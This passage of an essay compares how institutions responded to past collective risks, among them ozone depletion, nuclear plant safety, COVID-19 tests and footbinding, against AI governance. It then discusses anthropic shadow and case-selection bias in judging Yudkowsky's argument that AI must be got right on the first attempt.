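| Case and result | Who had to act | Was the harm visible? | Speed of feedback | Substitute | Enforcement | First failure survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
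| Infant nutrition: fixed late | One manufacturer, one regulator, many hospitals | To few people | Months | Yes | Nobody could make the manufacturer apply | Yes |
| Catheter infections: much reduced | Thousands of hospital units | Once units counted infections | Weeks | Yes | Medicare payments | Yes |
| Bank of Japan: changed late | Nine board members | Experts disagreed | Years | Yes | Government appointments | Yes |
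| American COVID-19 tests: late | Two agencies, many laboratories | Not at first | Weeks | Yes | Federal authorisation | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccines: fast | Several companies and governments | Yes | Months | Only costly ones | Purchase contracts | Yes |
| American nuclear plants: improved after an accident | A few dozen utilities | After 1979 | Years | Not needed | Regulator and insurer | Yes |
| Ozone layer: recovering | Nearly all countries, few producers | Only to instruments | Years | For most uses | Trade ban | Yes |
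| Climate change: slow progress | Nearly all countries, countless producers | Increasingly | Decades | For some uses | None under the Paris Agreement | Yes, so far |
| Footbinding: ended within a generation | Millions of families | Yes | Months | Yes | Family honour | Yes |
| AI: undecided | Two leading governments, a handful of companies | In small incidents | Quick for small faults, unknown for the worst | No | Mostly voluntary | Disputed |

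Having few decision-makers does not guarantee speed. Nine people at the Bank of Japan took years to change a policy, while millions of Chinese families gave up footbinding within a generation. The infants' case shows that a good substitute isn't enough either. Differences in enforcement match the results somewhat better than either of these. The nuclear plants and the ozone treaty had substantial penalties, the Paris Agreement has none, and the larger samples of treaties and shared resources show the same pattern. AI has the advantage that few governments and companies need to agree, but it has no substitute and little enforcement.

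The last column matters most for Yudkowsky's argument, but all nine cases have the same entry there, so they can't test that part of the argument. More history wouldn't help much, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone. The record would contain no such failure, however likely one had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

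Nuclear tests are the nearest thing to a precedent for getting a first try right by calculation, and their record is mixed. Before the first atomic test in 1945, careful physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. Nine years later, similarly careful designers made a large error in a similar calculation. Their American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing.

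The nine cases were also chosen for their outcomes. The two hospital cases and the Bank of Japan come from Yudkowsky, who wanted examples of failure. People who want examples of success often cite the ozone layer, the nuclear plants and footbinding. Problems that institutions handled quietly, or that are still half solved after decades, are mostly missing, so the share of successes among the nine can't be read as a general success rate.

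Choosing nine cases at random would have removed this bias, but a random sample that small can easily be unrepresentative, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) caution in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. If institutions failed half the time, about 18 per cent of random samples of nine cases would still include at least seven failures or at least seven successes.

A better estimate would need a longer list, drawn up before the results were known. Britain, for example, has published a register of national risks since 2008. Researchers could take every danger in an early edition, agree on an adequate response to each, and check what the government had done within ten years. The sample would still leave out dangers officials had overlooked, but it would include problems they quietly solved.
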